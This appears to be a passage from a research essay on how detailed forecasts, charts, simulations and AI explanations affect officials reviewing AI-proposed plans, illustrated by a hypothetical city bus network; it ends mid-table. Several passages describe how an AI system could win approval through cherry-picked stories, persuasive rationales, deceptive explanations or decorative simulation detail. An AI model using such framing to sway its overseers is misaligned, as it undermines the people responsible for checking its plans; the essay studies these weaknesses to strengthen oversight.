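The theory has been less accurate when people judge a whole list in a single answer. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples had no effect and that listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. The formula can't explain this, because it implies that adding examples never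 reduces support. One suggestion is that atypical examples lead people to think of a narrower category.

In the six studies of *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. They also found that the longer description was harder to take in, and that people treated this difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable.

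A long list of risks therefore does not guarantee caution. If the bus forecast lists "a burst water main, a royal visit, a film shoot or any other disruption", the officer might judge disruption less likely than if the forecast had used only the word "disruption", even though every item is possible. Putting driver shortages and roadworks first should avoid that. Asking the officer to estimate each risk separately would probably raise their overall estimate more reliably, though perhaps too far.

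### Schedules and the planning fallacy

A plan's forecast usually includes how long the work will take, and people are poor judges of this for their own projects. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when one knows that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 37 students finishing a thesis expected to need 34 days on average and took 56. Even their estimates of how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days.

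A detailed schedule can be too optimistic even if each line is reasonable. Suppose the bus plan has ten tasks done one after another, and each takes one week 80% of the time and three weeks otherwise. A planner might give each task its most likely time, one week, and forecast ten weeks. The expected time is 14 weeks, because each task takes 1.4 weeks on average. If delays are independent, the chance of finishing in ten weeks is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

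Asking people to describe how things could go wrong is an obvious remedy that did little in experiments Newby-Clark and colleagues reported in 2000. In three experiments, people wrote a pessimistic scenario for a task of their own, either by itself or with an optimistic one. Their predictions barely changed, and they rated the pessimistic scenarios as less plausible. In a further experiment, people ignored pessimistic scenarios even when these were plausible. They did consider such scenarios when predicting how long someone else would take.

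That exception is good news for an officer reviewing an AI system's plan. Because the plan is somebody else's, a forecast that included a believable story of delay might have some effect. The effect might be smaller if the officer had asked for the plan, spent weeks revising it with the AI system and come to think of it as their own.

Breaking the work into parts does more to correct optimism. In five experiments published in 2004, Kruger and Evans asked people to estimate how long tasks such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food would take them. Those who first listed the subtasks gave longer estimates. In the three experiments that measured how long people actually took, the longer estimates were more accurate. Listing subtasks made more difference for tasks with many parts, so it might help a good deal with a bus network.

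As in support theory, the effect of naming parts of a task depends on how typical those parts are. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas reported in 2014 that naming unusually long parts raised people's estimates of the task's duration, while naming unusually short ones lowered them. When Buehler and Griffin asked people in 2003 to make specific plans for their holiday shopping or an assignment, their predictions became more optimistic, but they didn't finish any sooner. People seem to imagine the work going smoothly when they tell a story about how it will unfold, while a list of everything that has to be done seems to remind them of work they had overlooked. Both add detail, so an experiment that only compared "detailed" with "brief" schedules could find an effect in either direction.

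### Expected and measured gains from AI tools

People also misjudge how much time AI itself will save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares expected with measured gains in programming and medicine. One of its cases is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They expected AI tools to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%.

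METR's trial used tools from early 2025. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect now. The programmers' failure to notice the slowdown may be more lasting. Lobentanzer describes a similar result among 252 physicians who used AI to write up their notes. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions had no overall relation to the measured change. The supplier of one tool had advertised savings of five minutes per patient, but a study of that tool measured about 46 seconds.

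In another trial, programmers underestimated how much an AI assistant had helped them. They finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with it but guessed that they had gained only about 35%. Lobentanzer attributes the difference between the two programming trials to the complexity of the work. In large existing projects, people had to check, correct and integrate the AI's output, and they hadn't allowed enough time for this.

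None of these studies varied how much detail people gave about the expected gains, so they can't show that detail caused the errors. But checking and correcting are the kind of subtasks that Kruger and Evans's method would bring to mind. Lobentanzer recommends subtracting the cost of human oversight from any forecast of benefits, and recording forecasts in the same units as the later results. Before accepting the ten-week forecast for the new bus network, a city that kept such records could check how late the AI system's earlier plans had run.

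## Experiments on charts, realistic images and virtual reality

In most of these experiments, people read about an outcome and had to picture it. A chart, film or headset can show it to them instead. Experiments comparing the two mostly find that showing is slightly more persuasive than telling, though many people assume it is far more powerful. They find larger effects on what people think the forecast means, which can improve or worsen their judgment.

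### Charts against tables and text

A popular claim is that charts persuade people because they look scientific. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink gave people a written description of a new drug, and some also saw a chart. Outside the Beltway's *Charts Are Persuasive!* reports that belief in the drug was 68% without the chart and 97% with it. That difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, more than four times the average effect of vivid messages on attitudes in Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis.

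Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried to replicate this result in four experiments with 623 people. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less so. They suspected that a chart might simply help people see how well the drug worked, and found that it did improve understanding, though probably only very slightly. The entry *Blinded with science* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt.

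Other experiments found that charts had a modest advantage. *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (Fratamico, 2014) describes one that Anshul Pandey and colleagues ran with 720 Americans. Participants rated how much they agreed with a claim, for example that violent video games don't contribute to youth violence. They then read evidence for it, with the figures in either charts or tables, and rated their agreement again. Charts were about 8% more persuasive than tables among people who had no strong opinion beforehand.

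Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda, in *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative* (2020), compared charts with text on a more contentious subject. They gave 160 Americans an interactive account of the opioid epidemic that argued for treatment centres and needle exchanges. Everyone read the same arguments, but half saw the supporting data in bar charts and half read it in sentences. Those who saw charts moved further towards the argument (d = 0.31, confidence interval 0 to 0.63), though the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

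The estimate matches Blondé and Girandola's average for vivid messages, but it may not apply to the bus officer because Heyer and colleagues measured attitudes after 22 minutes of one-sided argument.

Charts have larger effects when they give people facts they didn't have. The World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018) describes an experiment with a chart showing that attacks on American and coalition forces in Iraq had fallen after the United States sent more troops. Among opponents of the war, about 56% of those who didn't see the chart wrongly believed that attacks had increased or stayed the same, compared with about a third of those who saw it. The experiment compared a chart with no chart, so the difference includes the effect of the information itself.

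Correcting a belief also doesn't necessarily change what someone wants to do. In *When do data visualizations persuade?*, Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023) showed people scatterplots of real data about COVID-19 vaccination and labour unions. People changed their beliefs about the correlations, but less when the data conflicted with strong views they already held. Their attitudes to vaccination and unions stayed the same. Similarly, a chart might convince the officer that journeys will be five minutes shorter without making them keener on the plan.

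The words around a chart can affect people's feelings too. *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026) reports an experiment on gun control in which everyone saw the same data, but the accompanying text described either particular events or the general problem. The choice of text had strong effects on emotion but no direct effect on policy attitudes. People whose negative feelings increased more also became more supportive of gun control, but feelings weren't randomly assigned, so the experiment can't show that one caused the other.

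Participants also thought the version about particular events argued more strongly for gun control. Readers of Freeman and colleagues' story about a drug noticed no such difference. An officer may therefore recognise some attempts to influence them through a story and miss others.

A chart's persuasiveness also depends on what it leaves out. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) tested "guardrails", comparison data added to a persuasive line chart. Guardrails made a significant difference to trust and accuracy for both topics tested, COVID-19 and share prices. Choosing the comparisons for the context they gave, instead of at random, made a further significant difference only to accuracy on share prices. A chart of shorter journeys on one bus route might similarly look less impressive if it also showed five other routes, even ones chosen at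 random.

### Error bars that answer the wrong question

A chart can also show how uncertain a forecast is, but people easily confuse two kinds of uncertainty. A confidence interval shows how precisely the forecaster knows an average, and it narrows with more data. A prediction interval shows how much individual outcomes vary, and more data doesn't narrow it much.

Suppose a simulation of the new bus network produces 10,000 independent journeys, with an average of 36 minutes and a standard deviation of 12. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 35.8 to 36.2 minutes, while the 95% prediction interval for a single journey is about 12 to 60 minutes. If journeys on the old network average 41 minutes with the same standard deviation, a random new journey is shorter than a random old one only about 62% of the time. A chart with confidence intervals would show two short error bars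 far apart, and an officer could easily conclude that almost every journey will get shorter.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested this mistake with 2,351 Americans. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice and win 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Distances varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Each participant saw a chart with one kind of interval, said how much they would pay for the special boulder, and estimated their chance of winning with it.

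| | Chart with confidence intervals | Chart with prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price offered | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Price offered when the caption described both intervals | 72 | 54 | 17.5 |

The correct price is 17.5 for someone who cares only about average winnings, because raising the chance of winning from 50% to 57% is worth 7% of 250. Even with the better chart, people offered nearly three times as much. Explaining both intervals in the caption narrowed the gap between the two charts but didn't close it, so an accurate caption may not fully correct a misleading picture.

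A second experiment by Hofman and colleagues came close to measuring discrimination because it also varied how good the boulder was. Its true chance of winning was 57% for some participants and 76% for others. People who saw confidence intervals gave estimates only 3 percentage points higher for the better boulder, compared with 10 points for people who saw prediction intervals. The confidence intervals made both boulders look better and made them harder to tell apart. Many people who saw them thought even the weaker boulder was almost certain to win, which left little room for a higher estimate.

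The second experiment also tested two less common displays. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the vertical axis to cover the range of individual slides, which made the difference between the boulders look smaller. For the weaker boulder, this reduced the average offer from 88 to 70. The other was a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation in which each frame shows one random outcome for each boulder. People who saw it offered 49, about the same as the 52 offered by people who saw prediction intervals.

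Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023) discusses later work by Sam Zhang, Patrick Heck and colleagues, who found the mistake among data scientists, university faculty and medical professionals.

If the city cares only about the bus plan's effect on total travel time, the average is the right figure and the confidence interval describes its precision. If the officer wants to know how many passengers will notice an improvement, the prediction interval is more useful. Neither interval accounts for the chance that the model of the city is wrong. The AI system could simulate a million journeys instead of 10,000 and make the confidence interval ten times narrower without making the model any more accurate.

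### Animated outcomes and average lines

Hypothetical outcome plots have also done well in other experiments. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes one in which people compared two or three uncertain quantities more accurately with these animations than with error bars or with violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is. Viewers of the animations can count how often one quantity is larger.

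This result is encouraging for the use of concrete detail in forecasts. Each frame shows a particular case, as Amina's story does, but the cases are chosen at random. An officer who watched fifty randomly chosen passengers make their old and new journeys would see some of them lose time. Amina's story might be equally true, but an AI system could have chosen her because her journey improved so much.

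Marking the average on such a display can distract people from the spread. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four displays of uncertainty, each with and without the averages marked. Adding the averages biased people's estimates of effect size and their decisions. The bias was small, so a city needn't remove the average from its charts, but printing a large "36 minutes" across the middle probably doesn't help.

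### Hurricane cones and tracks

Weather forecasters have to show uncertainty on a map, where every shape can look like a physical object. The American National Hurricane Center draws a cone that widens ahead of the storm as the forecast gets less certain. The cone does not show the size of the storm. The storm's centre has about a 66% chance of falling within it.

Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, compared the cone with an ensemble display, which draws many possible tracks as separate lines. About 180 students in Utah each saw one of the two displays and judged how large or strong the hurricane would be when it reached an oil rig. Afterwards, 70% of those who saw the cone said it showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. Fewer of those who saw the cone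 recognised that forecasters were less certain about the storm's later path (39%, compared with 53% of those who saw the tracks).

The tracks caused a different error. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The correct answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast, because more of the storm's possible paths passed near it. Students wrongly chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when it was on one of the tracks shown, but in only 12 of 688 when the closer rig was on one. The tracks were a sample of possible paths, but many students treated a single track as a prediction that the storm would go exactly there.

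A third experiment, in which 35 students could also answer "equal damage", had a similar result. In trials where students chose a rig, they picked the farther one 238 of 420 times when it was on a line and 1 of 481 times when it wasn't.

A headset tour of the bus network has the same weakness as a single line, because it usually shows one run of the simulation. If the number 22 arrives on time in that run, the officer may remember a punctual bus, even if it was late in a third of the other runs. Showing several runs, including bad ones, would correct this but would make the tour longer. Drawing all the runs on one map might be quicker, but the officer might then pay too much attention to any line that passed through a familiar street.

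### Win probabilities and pandemic forecasts

Forecasters can also express the same uncertainty in different numbers. Suppose a candidate's expected share of a two-party vote is 52%, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The candidate then has about an 84% chance of winning, but "52%" sounds like a close race and "84%" like a safe lead. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reported experiments in which forecasts of the chance of victory made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them, and reduced voting.

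An AI system could present the bus plan in either form. The chart of journey times gave a most likely value of 36 minutes and a range from 33 to 40. If that range is a 95% interval, there is at least a 97% chance that the average journey will be shorter than the present 41 minutes. An officer who saw only that percentage might not realise that the improvement could be as small as one minute.

The choice of scale also matters. Markant and colleagues describe two online experiments in which Lace Padilla and other researchers showed people COVID-19 forecasts from the American public health agency. The number of models shown and the use of cumulative totals both affected how risky people thought the disease was. A cumulative total of deaths cannot fall, so its line keeps rising even when the epidemic is fading. A cumulative chart of hours saved by the new bus network would also keep rising even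 if the weekly savings were shrinking.

Showing uncertainty can also give people a reason to ignore a forecast they don't like. In Markant and colleagues' experiment with scatterplots, some people saw only the line that best fitted the data, and others also saw a range of plausible lines. People whose attitudes conflicted with the data changed their beliefs less than others did, and this resistance was stronger when the display showed the uncertainty. Their added caution may have been justified, since the extra lines were real information. But an officer who already opposed the bus plan could take the wide range as support for that view, while one who favoured the plan might barely notice the range.

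### Video compared with a transcript

Political consultants and their critics often assume that video, with its faces, voices and movement, persuades people much more than text does. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested this with 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. One study used political advertisements, and the other used popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript or see nothing. The transcripts included every spoken word and described the important visual details, so the two versions contained nearly the same information.

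| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event took place, video compared with text | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with text | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text compared with nothing | +0.07 | +0.14 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Video made people noticeably more likely to believe that an event had happened, for instance that a senator had called for free college tuition, but only slightly more likely to agree with the senator. A shift of 0.08 to 0.11 would raise approval of a plan from 50% to about 53% or 54%. The results were similar for people of different ages, parties and styles of thinking, and Wittenberg and colleagues found almost no sign that video made people more interested in the subject.

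Even these small effects may be overestimates, because transcripts are dull to read. A well-written article could be more persuasive than a transcript and might match the video.

It is less clear how the effect on belief would carry over to forecasts. A recording is evidence that something happened, so people have some reason to trust it more than a written report. A video of next year's bus network isn't a recording, so if it makes the officer think the new network is more likely to run as planned, the officer is treating it as if it were evidence. Wittenberg and colleagues didn't test this, because all their clips showed the past. But Carroll's students judged an election result more likely after imagining it, which suggests that a video of a forecast could also raise belief.

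Experiments with fake videos offer some reassurance. Viewers found an early deepfake of a Dutch politician less credible than the genuine video it was made from, and it persuaded people no more than text did. But some early deepfakes had visible flaws, and AI systems can now produce much more realistic video, so these results may understate the effect of a synthetic bus ride that looks like real footage.

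### The preference for realistic displays

An officer choosing between a map and a realistic simulation might well choose the simulation, even for tasks where the map works better. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes this pattern in a series of studies for the US Navy. Users repeatedly preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. Smallman and St. John call this misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays "naive realism".

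One set of studies compared two ways of showing ships and aircraft on a display: small, realistic three-dimensional models and flat military symbols. Users liked the models and expected them to help, but they identified objects better with the symbols in tests of naming, memory and visual search. Many real aircraft look alike, and so do realistic models of them, while the symbols were designed to be easy to tell apart. A three-dimensional view can also make it hard to see whether an aircraft is turning or descending.

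Realistic perspective views also made distances harder to judge. Depth shrinks faster than width as a scene recedes, but people tend to assume that both shrink at the same rate. They therefore underestimate distances towards the back of the scene, and the error grows with distance. An officer standing at a virtual bus stop might misjudge a 500-metre walk in the same way, though the number would be clear on a map.

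The clearest case involved monitoring a busy display for changes. People often miss changes, especially after an interruption, and they overestimate how many they catch. Smallman and St. John built a tool that detected important changes and listed them in a table. It improved response times by up to 80%, and users no longer missed any changes. Smallman and St. John later compared it with an instant replay, which let users watch recent events again at high speed. Many users and some professional colleagues expected the replay to be useful, but people did worse with it than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones.

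Reviewing a revised plan is a similar task. Suppose the AI system changes twelve things in the bus network after the officer's first review. Touring the simulation again would correspond to the replay, and reading a list of the changes would correspond to the table. An officer who took the tour could easily miss that a stop had moved round the corner, and might still feel sure they had seen everything.

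Smallman and St. John were summarising their own research in a magazine for designers, and they had an interest in their tool's success. Their users also had to judge positions and movements quickly and precisely. An officer who wants to know whether a new square will feel pleasant to wait in has a different task, and a realistic picture could be the best way to answer that question. It is probably safer to conclude that asking officers which display they like best won't show a city which one helps them decide.

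### Renderings and virtual reality

Architects have shown clients realistic pictures of unbuilt projects for much longer than AI systems have, so their pictures can be used to check such forecasts against results. In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2015), Downes and Lange compared images of landscape and building projects made before construction with photographs taken afterwards, and found differences. Nobody in the study had to approve the projects, so it can't show how much the differences would have affected a decision.

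Some differences between written plans and realistic pictures are hard to avoid. A written plan can mention "trees along the pavement" without describing them, but a realistic picture has to show trees of a certain age, in a certain season and weather. An architect who wants approval has an incentive to show mature trees on a sunny day in June, although real saplings may take twenty years to look like that. The picture may therefore be accurate for some future afternoon but unrepresentative of most.

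Designers of virtual reality make similar choices about an entire scene, which then surrounds the viewer. Supporters have called virtual reality an "empathy machine" because it can put people in someone else's position. *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Herrera and Konrath, 2021), a meta-analysis of 43 studies with 5,644 participants, found that people felt more for others after virtual reality but didn't get better at understanding their points of view. Virtual reality also didn't increase empathy more than cheaper methods such as reading about someone or imagining their situation.

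An officer who rode Amina's bus in a headset might therefore feel her relief without learning much about what other passengers need. However, the meta-analysis is about empathy, and approving a plan is an action. In *Building Long-Term Empathy* (2018), Herrera and colleagues measured both empathy and action. Some participants experienced losing their home in virtual reality, while others read a story about it and imagined it happening to them. A second experiment added a group that went through the same scenes on an ordinary computer screen.

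All these groups reported similar levels of empathy, but more than four in five people who used virtual reality signed a petition for affordable housing, compared with about two in three of those who read the story or used a screen. Signing a petition is close to approving a plan, so this is some of the most relevant evidence that immersion can affect approval even when people report similar feelings.

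This is still only one pair of experiments. The petition supported a cause that the experience promoted, and signing it took little effort. Participants may also have felt that the researchers wanted them to sign, particularly after trying impressive equipment. A better test for the bus plan would be to give officers tours of both good and bad networks and count how often they approve each.

### When realism adds information

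In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury* (1997), Kassin and Dunn ran something close to that test with mock jurors, who had to decide whether a man who fell to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. In one version of the evidence, the body had landed 5 to 10 feet from the building, which suggests a slip. In another, it had landed 20 to 25 feet away, which suggests a jump. Some jurors only heard testimony about this, and others also watched a computer animation.

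Jurors' judgments agreed better with the physical evidence when they saw a neutral animation than when they heard only the testimony. When the animation showed one side's account of the fall, they more often reached conclusions that contradicted the evidence. The neutral animation let jurors see distances that are hard to interpret in feet. The partisan animation also showed them one side's version of how the man had left the building, which was what they were supposed to decide.

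A forecast of a plan can have the same flaw. If the officer has to judge whether passengers will use the new hospital stop, a simulation that shows a cheerful crowd there assumes that they will. A simulation that showed the stop, the hospital entrance and the busy road between them would give the officer information on which to base that judgment.

Realism helped most clearly in a robot-arm experiment described in *Communicating and Controlling Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed-Reality Head-Mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019). Thirty-two people judged whether the arm's planned movement would hit blocks on a table. They did the task with a mixed-reality headset that drew the planned movement over their view of the real arm and table, with an ordinary two-dimensional display, and with no preview. Accuracy was 16% higher with the headset than with the next best method,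 and the task took 62% less time.

This experiment resembles the approval of an AI plan more closely than most of the others. The machine proposes an action, the forecast shows what it will do, and a person has to recognise the bad proposals. Every plan also has a correct answer, although overall accuracy doesn't separate discrimination from response bias.

The headset worked well partly because whether an arm will hit a block depends on positions in three dimensions, and a flat screen shows only two. Smallman and St. John's perspective displays also appeared on flat screens, so users had to work out the depth themselves. Another advantage was that the software had to invent little of the preview, since the table and blocks were real and the arm's path came from the plan.

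Most forecasts of social plans mix a model's results with details the model didn't produce. In the bus simulation, the traffic model may have calculated the arrival times and the length of the queue, but it doesn't predict the weather, the passengers' faces or the state of the paintwork. Someone has to choose these, or an image generator fills them in with whatever usually appears in pictures of bus stops. Because they look just as real as the queue, an officer can't tell from the picture which details come from the model and which are decoration, and might approve the plan because of the decoration.

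If the simulation draws its street furniture from the plan, an officer who notices that the hospital stop has no shelter has found a real fault. If the software instead adds a standard shelter to every stop because bus stops usually have one, the officer will see a shelter that nobody intends to build, and looking at the picture for longer would only make the officer surer that the plan includes it.

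## Experiments on AI recommendations and AI plans

An AI system that forecasts a plan's outcome will usually also list the plan's steps and explain why it recommends them. For the bus plan, the steps might include moving the hospital stop and retraining the drivers. The explanation might be that the old routes overlap in the centre and delay one another. The forecast is that the average journey will fall from 41 minutes to 36. The officer can compare the steps with what the city asked for and check a map to see whether the routes overlap, but nobody can fully check the forecast until the new network is running.

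Most experiments with AI advice have varied the explanation, and a few have varied how much control people have over a plan's steps. They have hardly varied forecasts, so their results apply to rich forecasts only by analogy. But many include both right and wrong advice, so they can show whether people got better or worse at telling them apart.

### Explanations of the same prediction

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether adults in an old census earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and a prediction from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, whose predictions were right about 70% of the time. Some people got no explanation of the prediction,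 while others read one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had a similar average length in all three styles.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but the results supported neither prediction. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Reliance rose with explanations, but only the neutral style increased it significantly over the bare prediction. The effect was weaker with the extremely persuasive style, whose exaggerated language may have put people off. A calm explanation of the bus plan might therefore influence the officer more than one that reads like an advertisement.

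Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions, which they hadn't planned to do. In every group, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

People followed a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate, partly because a small rise in reliance has little effect on accuracy. Suppose explanations raise reliance by 5 percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike. If the model is right 70% of the time, people gain 3.5 points of accuracy where it is right and lose 1.5 where it is wrong. The net gain is 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people per style could easily miss. Explanations may only have made people more willing to accept any prediction, so the flat accuracy doesn't prove that explanations made people worse at telling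 right predictions from wrong ones.

There was also weak evidence of other harms. About 31% of people who saw a neutral explanation or none did better than the model, compared with 23% of those who read a persuasive one, but the difference was not statistically significant. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

The length of an explanation may matter as well as its style. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence in each answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A bus forecast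 could likewise help the officer by using more tentative wording where the city model's predictions are less certain.

All these explanations supported the model's best guess. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This may be because a deceptive explanation can include whatever reasons sound best, while an honest one is limited to the real reasons. But the experiment involved false claims, so it can't show how far an AI system could mislead people with true ones.

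### A field experiment with real proposals

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a decision much closer to approving a plan than the one in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, where people had no stake in whether a student passed. They used 48 applications to a competition on fair access to health care run by MIT Solve, which funds entrepreneurs with social aims. In total, 228 people made 3,002 screening decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

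Lane and colleagues report that screeners with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with its recommendations, probably meaning 19 percentage points. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 summary of the study, screeners without AI made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time, and screeners with either form of AI help did so about 75% of the time. That is a gap of about 21 points, whereas a 19% increase on 54% would reach only 64%. Either way, the figure measures the effect of seeing a recommendation, not the effect of the rationale.

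The researchers judged the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the verdicts of a panel of experts. The 2025 paper reports that both groups with AI did better than people alone, and that the rationale brought no further improvement. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the newest version reports instead that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with a rationale did not, even though people complied more with the latter. The rationales mainly made screeners more willing to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, so they turned down substantially more good proposals.

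Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when the AI wrongly recommended rejecting a good proposal, screeners overrode it about 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, but about 40% of the time if they also read a rationale. The study included only 48 proposals, so these percentages may depend heavily on a few of them.

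That is a large difference, and yet the overall rate of agreement with the AI was about the same in both groups.

The screeners also rejected more of the bad proposals when they read a rationale, according to Okoone. This looks like a stricter standard for approval, though the screeners could also have become somewhat worse at telling good proposals from bad ones. A rejection is easy to justify because it spends no money and nobody finds out what the proposal would have achieved. A fluent argument against a proposal may therefore have been enough to make a doubtful screener reject it.

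The rationales in this experiment had their effect when they supported rejection, whereas an AI system that proposes a bus plan is normally arguing for approval. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, reports this more clearly. The rationale made no difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on objective grounds. When the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without one. The effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners.

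So the experiment gives little reason to expect that a written rationale would make the officer approve more plans. It is better evidence of how the officer would respond to a second AI system that reviews the plan and advises against it. A city might well add such a system as a safeguard, and its explanations could lead officers to reject good plans, particularly when the objection is a matter of taste.

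The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to override the AI, especially when they were shown a rationale. They may have noticed weak reasoning by reading closely, but screeners who already disagreed with the AI would also have had more reason to click.

### Tasks where explanations helped

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easily people can check it. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues that used two tasks. In one, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. In the other, they answered questions about logical arguments from the American law school admission test. Some people saw the AI's answer with an estimated probability that it was right, and others saw it with an explanation written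 by a language model.

| Task and type of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probability | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic questions, probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

SmarterArticles gives most of these figures. The other three (57.0%, 55.0% and 89.2%) can be calculated from them, using the fact that the AI was right 60% of the time.

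On the puzzles, people with an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as if they were just following it more. On the logic questions, they did better whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%, while even people given explanations by human experts reached only 55.5%.

The results are uncertain because each group had about 20 people. In the puzzle experiment, the differences in how often people corrected the AI's errors were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues first titled their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", but in August 2026 they revised it and concluded that no single form of help works for every task.

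SmarterArticles suggests that the explanations of the logic questions were easier to check. If the AI says that an argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can reread the argument to see whether it does. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate a description in words back into a visual pattern, and many people may not bother. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different AI models and different styles of explanation.

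In five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking worth the effort. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos describes an older reading comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task. It isn't surprising that people just accepted the AI's answer.

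Other experiments also had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved people's decisions. DHInsights (2026) reports on a skin lesion study in which adding explanations to an AI's prediction did more harm than good in some situations.

One of Cohen and colleagues' results is a more worrying sign about rich forecasts. They had 27 people answer each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence barely changed when people saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. An officer who reads three numbers and then tours a simulation might likewise make the same decision but feel surer of it.

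A forecast is harder to check than either kind of explanation, because the events haven't happened yet. Rich detail could still help if it concerned things the officer already knows. For example, the AI system could first simulate the present bus network. If the simulated number 22 bus ran on time on a street where the real one is always late, the officer would have a good reason to doubt the simulation of next year.

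### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

People can miss serious mistakes in a list of steps, even though it looks easier to check than a forecast. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people do six everyday tasks with an AI agent, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted that the plan could produce the correct result.

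Some participants could edit the plan, and some could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out. One group of 63 people could do neither, so their answers show how much they trusted each plan as the agent wrote it. The last column shows how often the agent then got the task right.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
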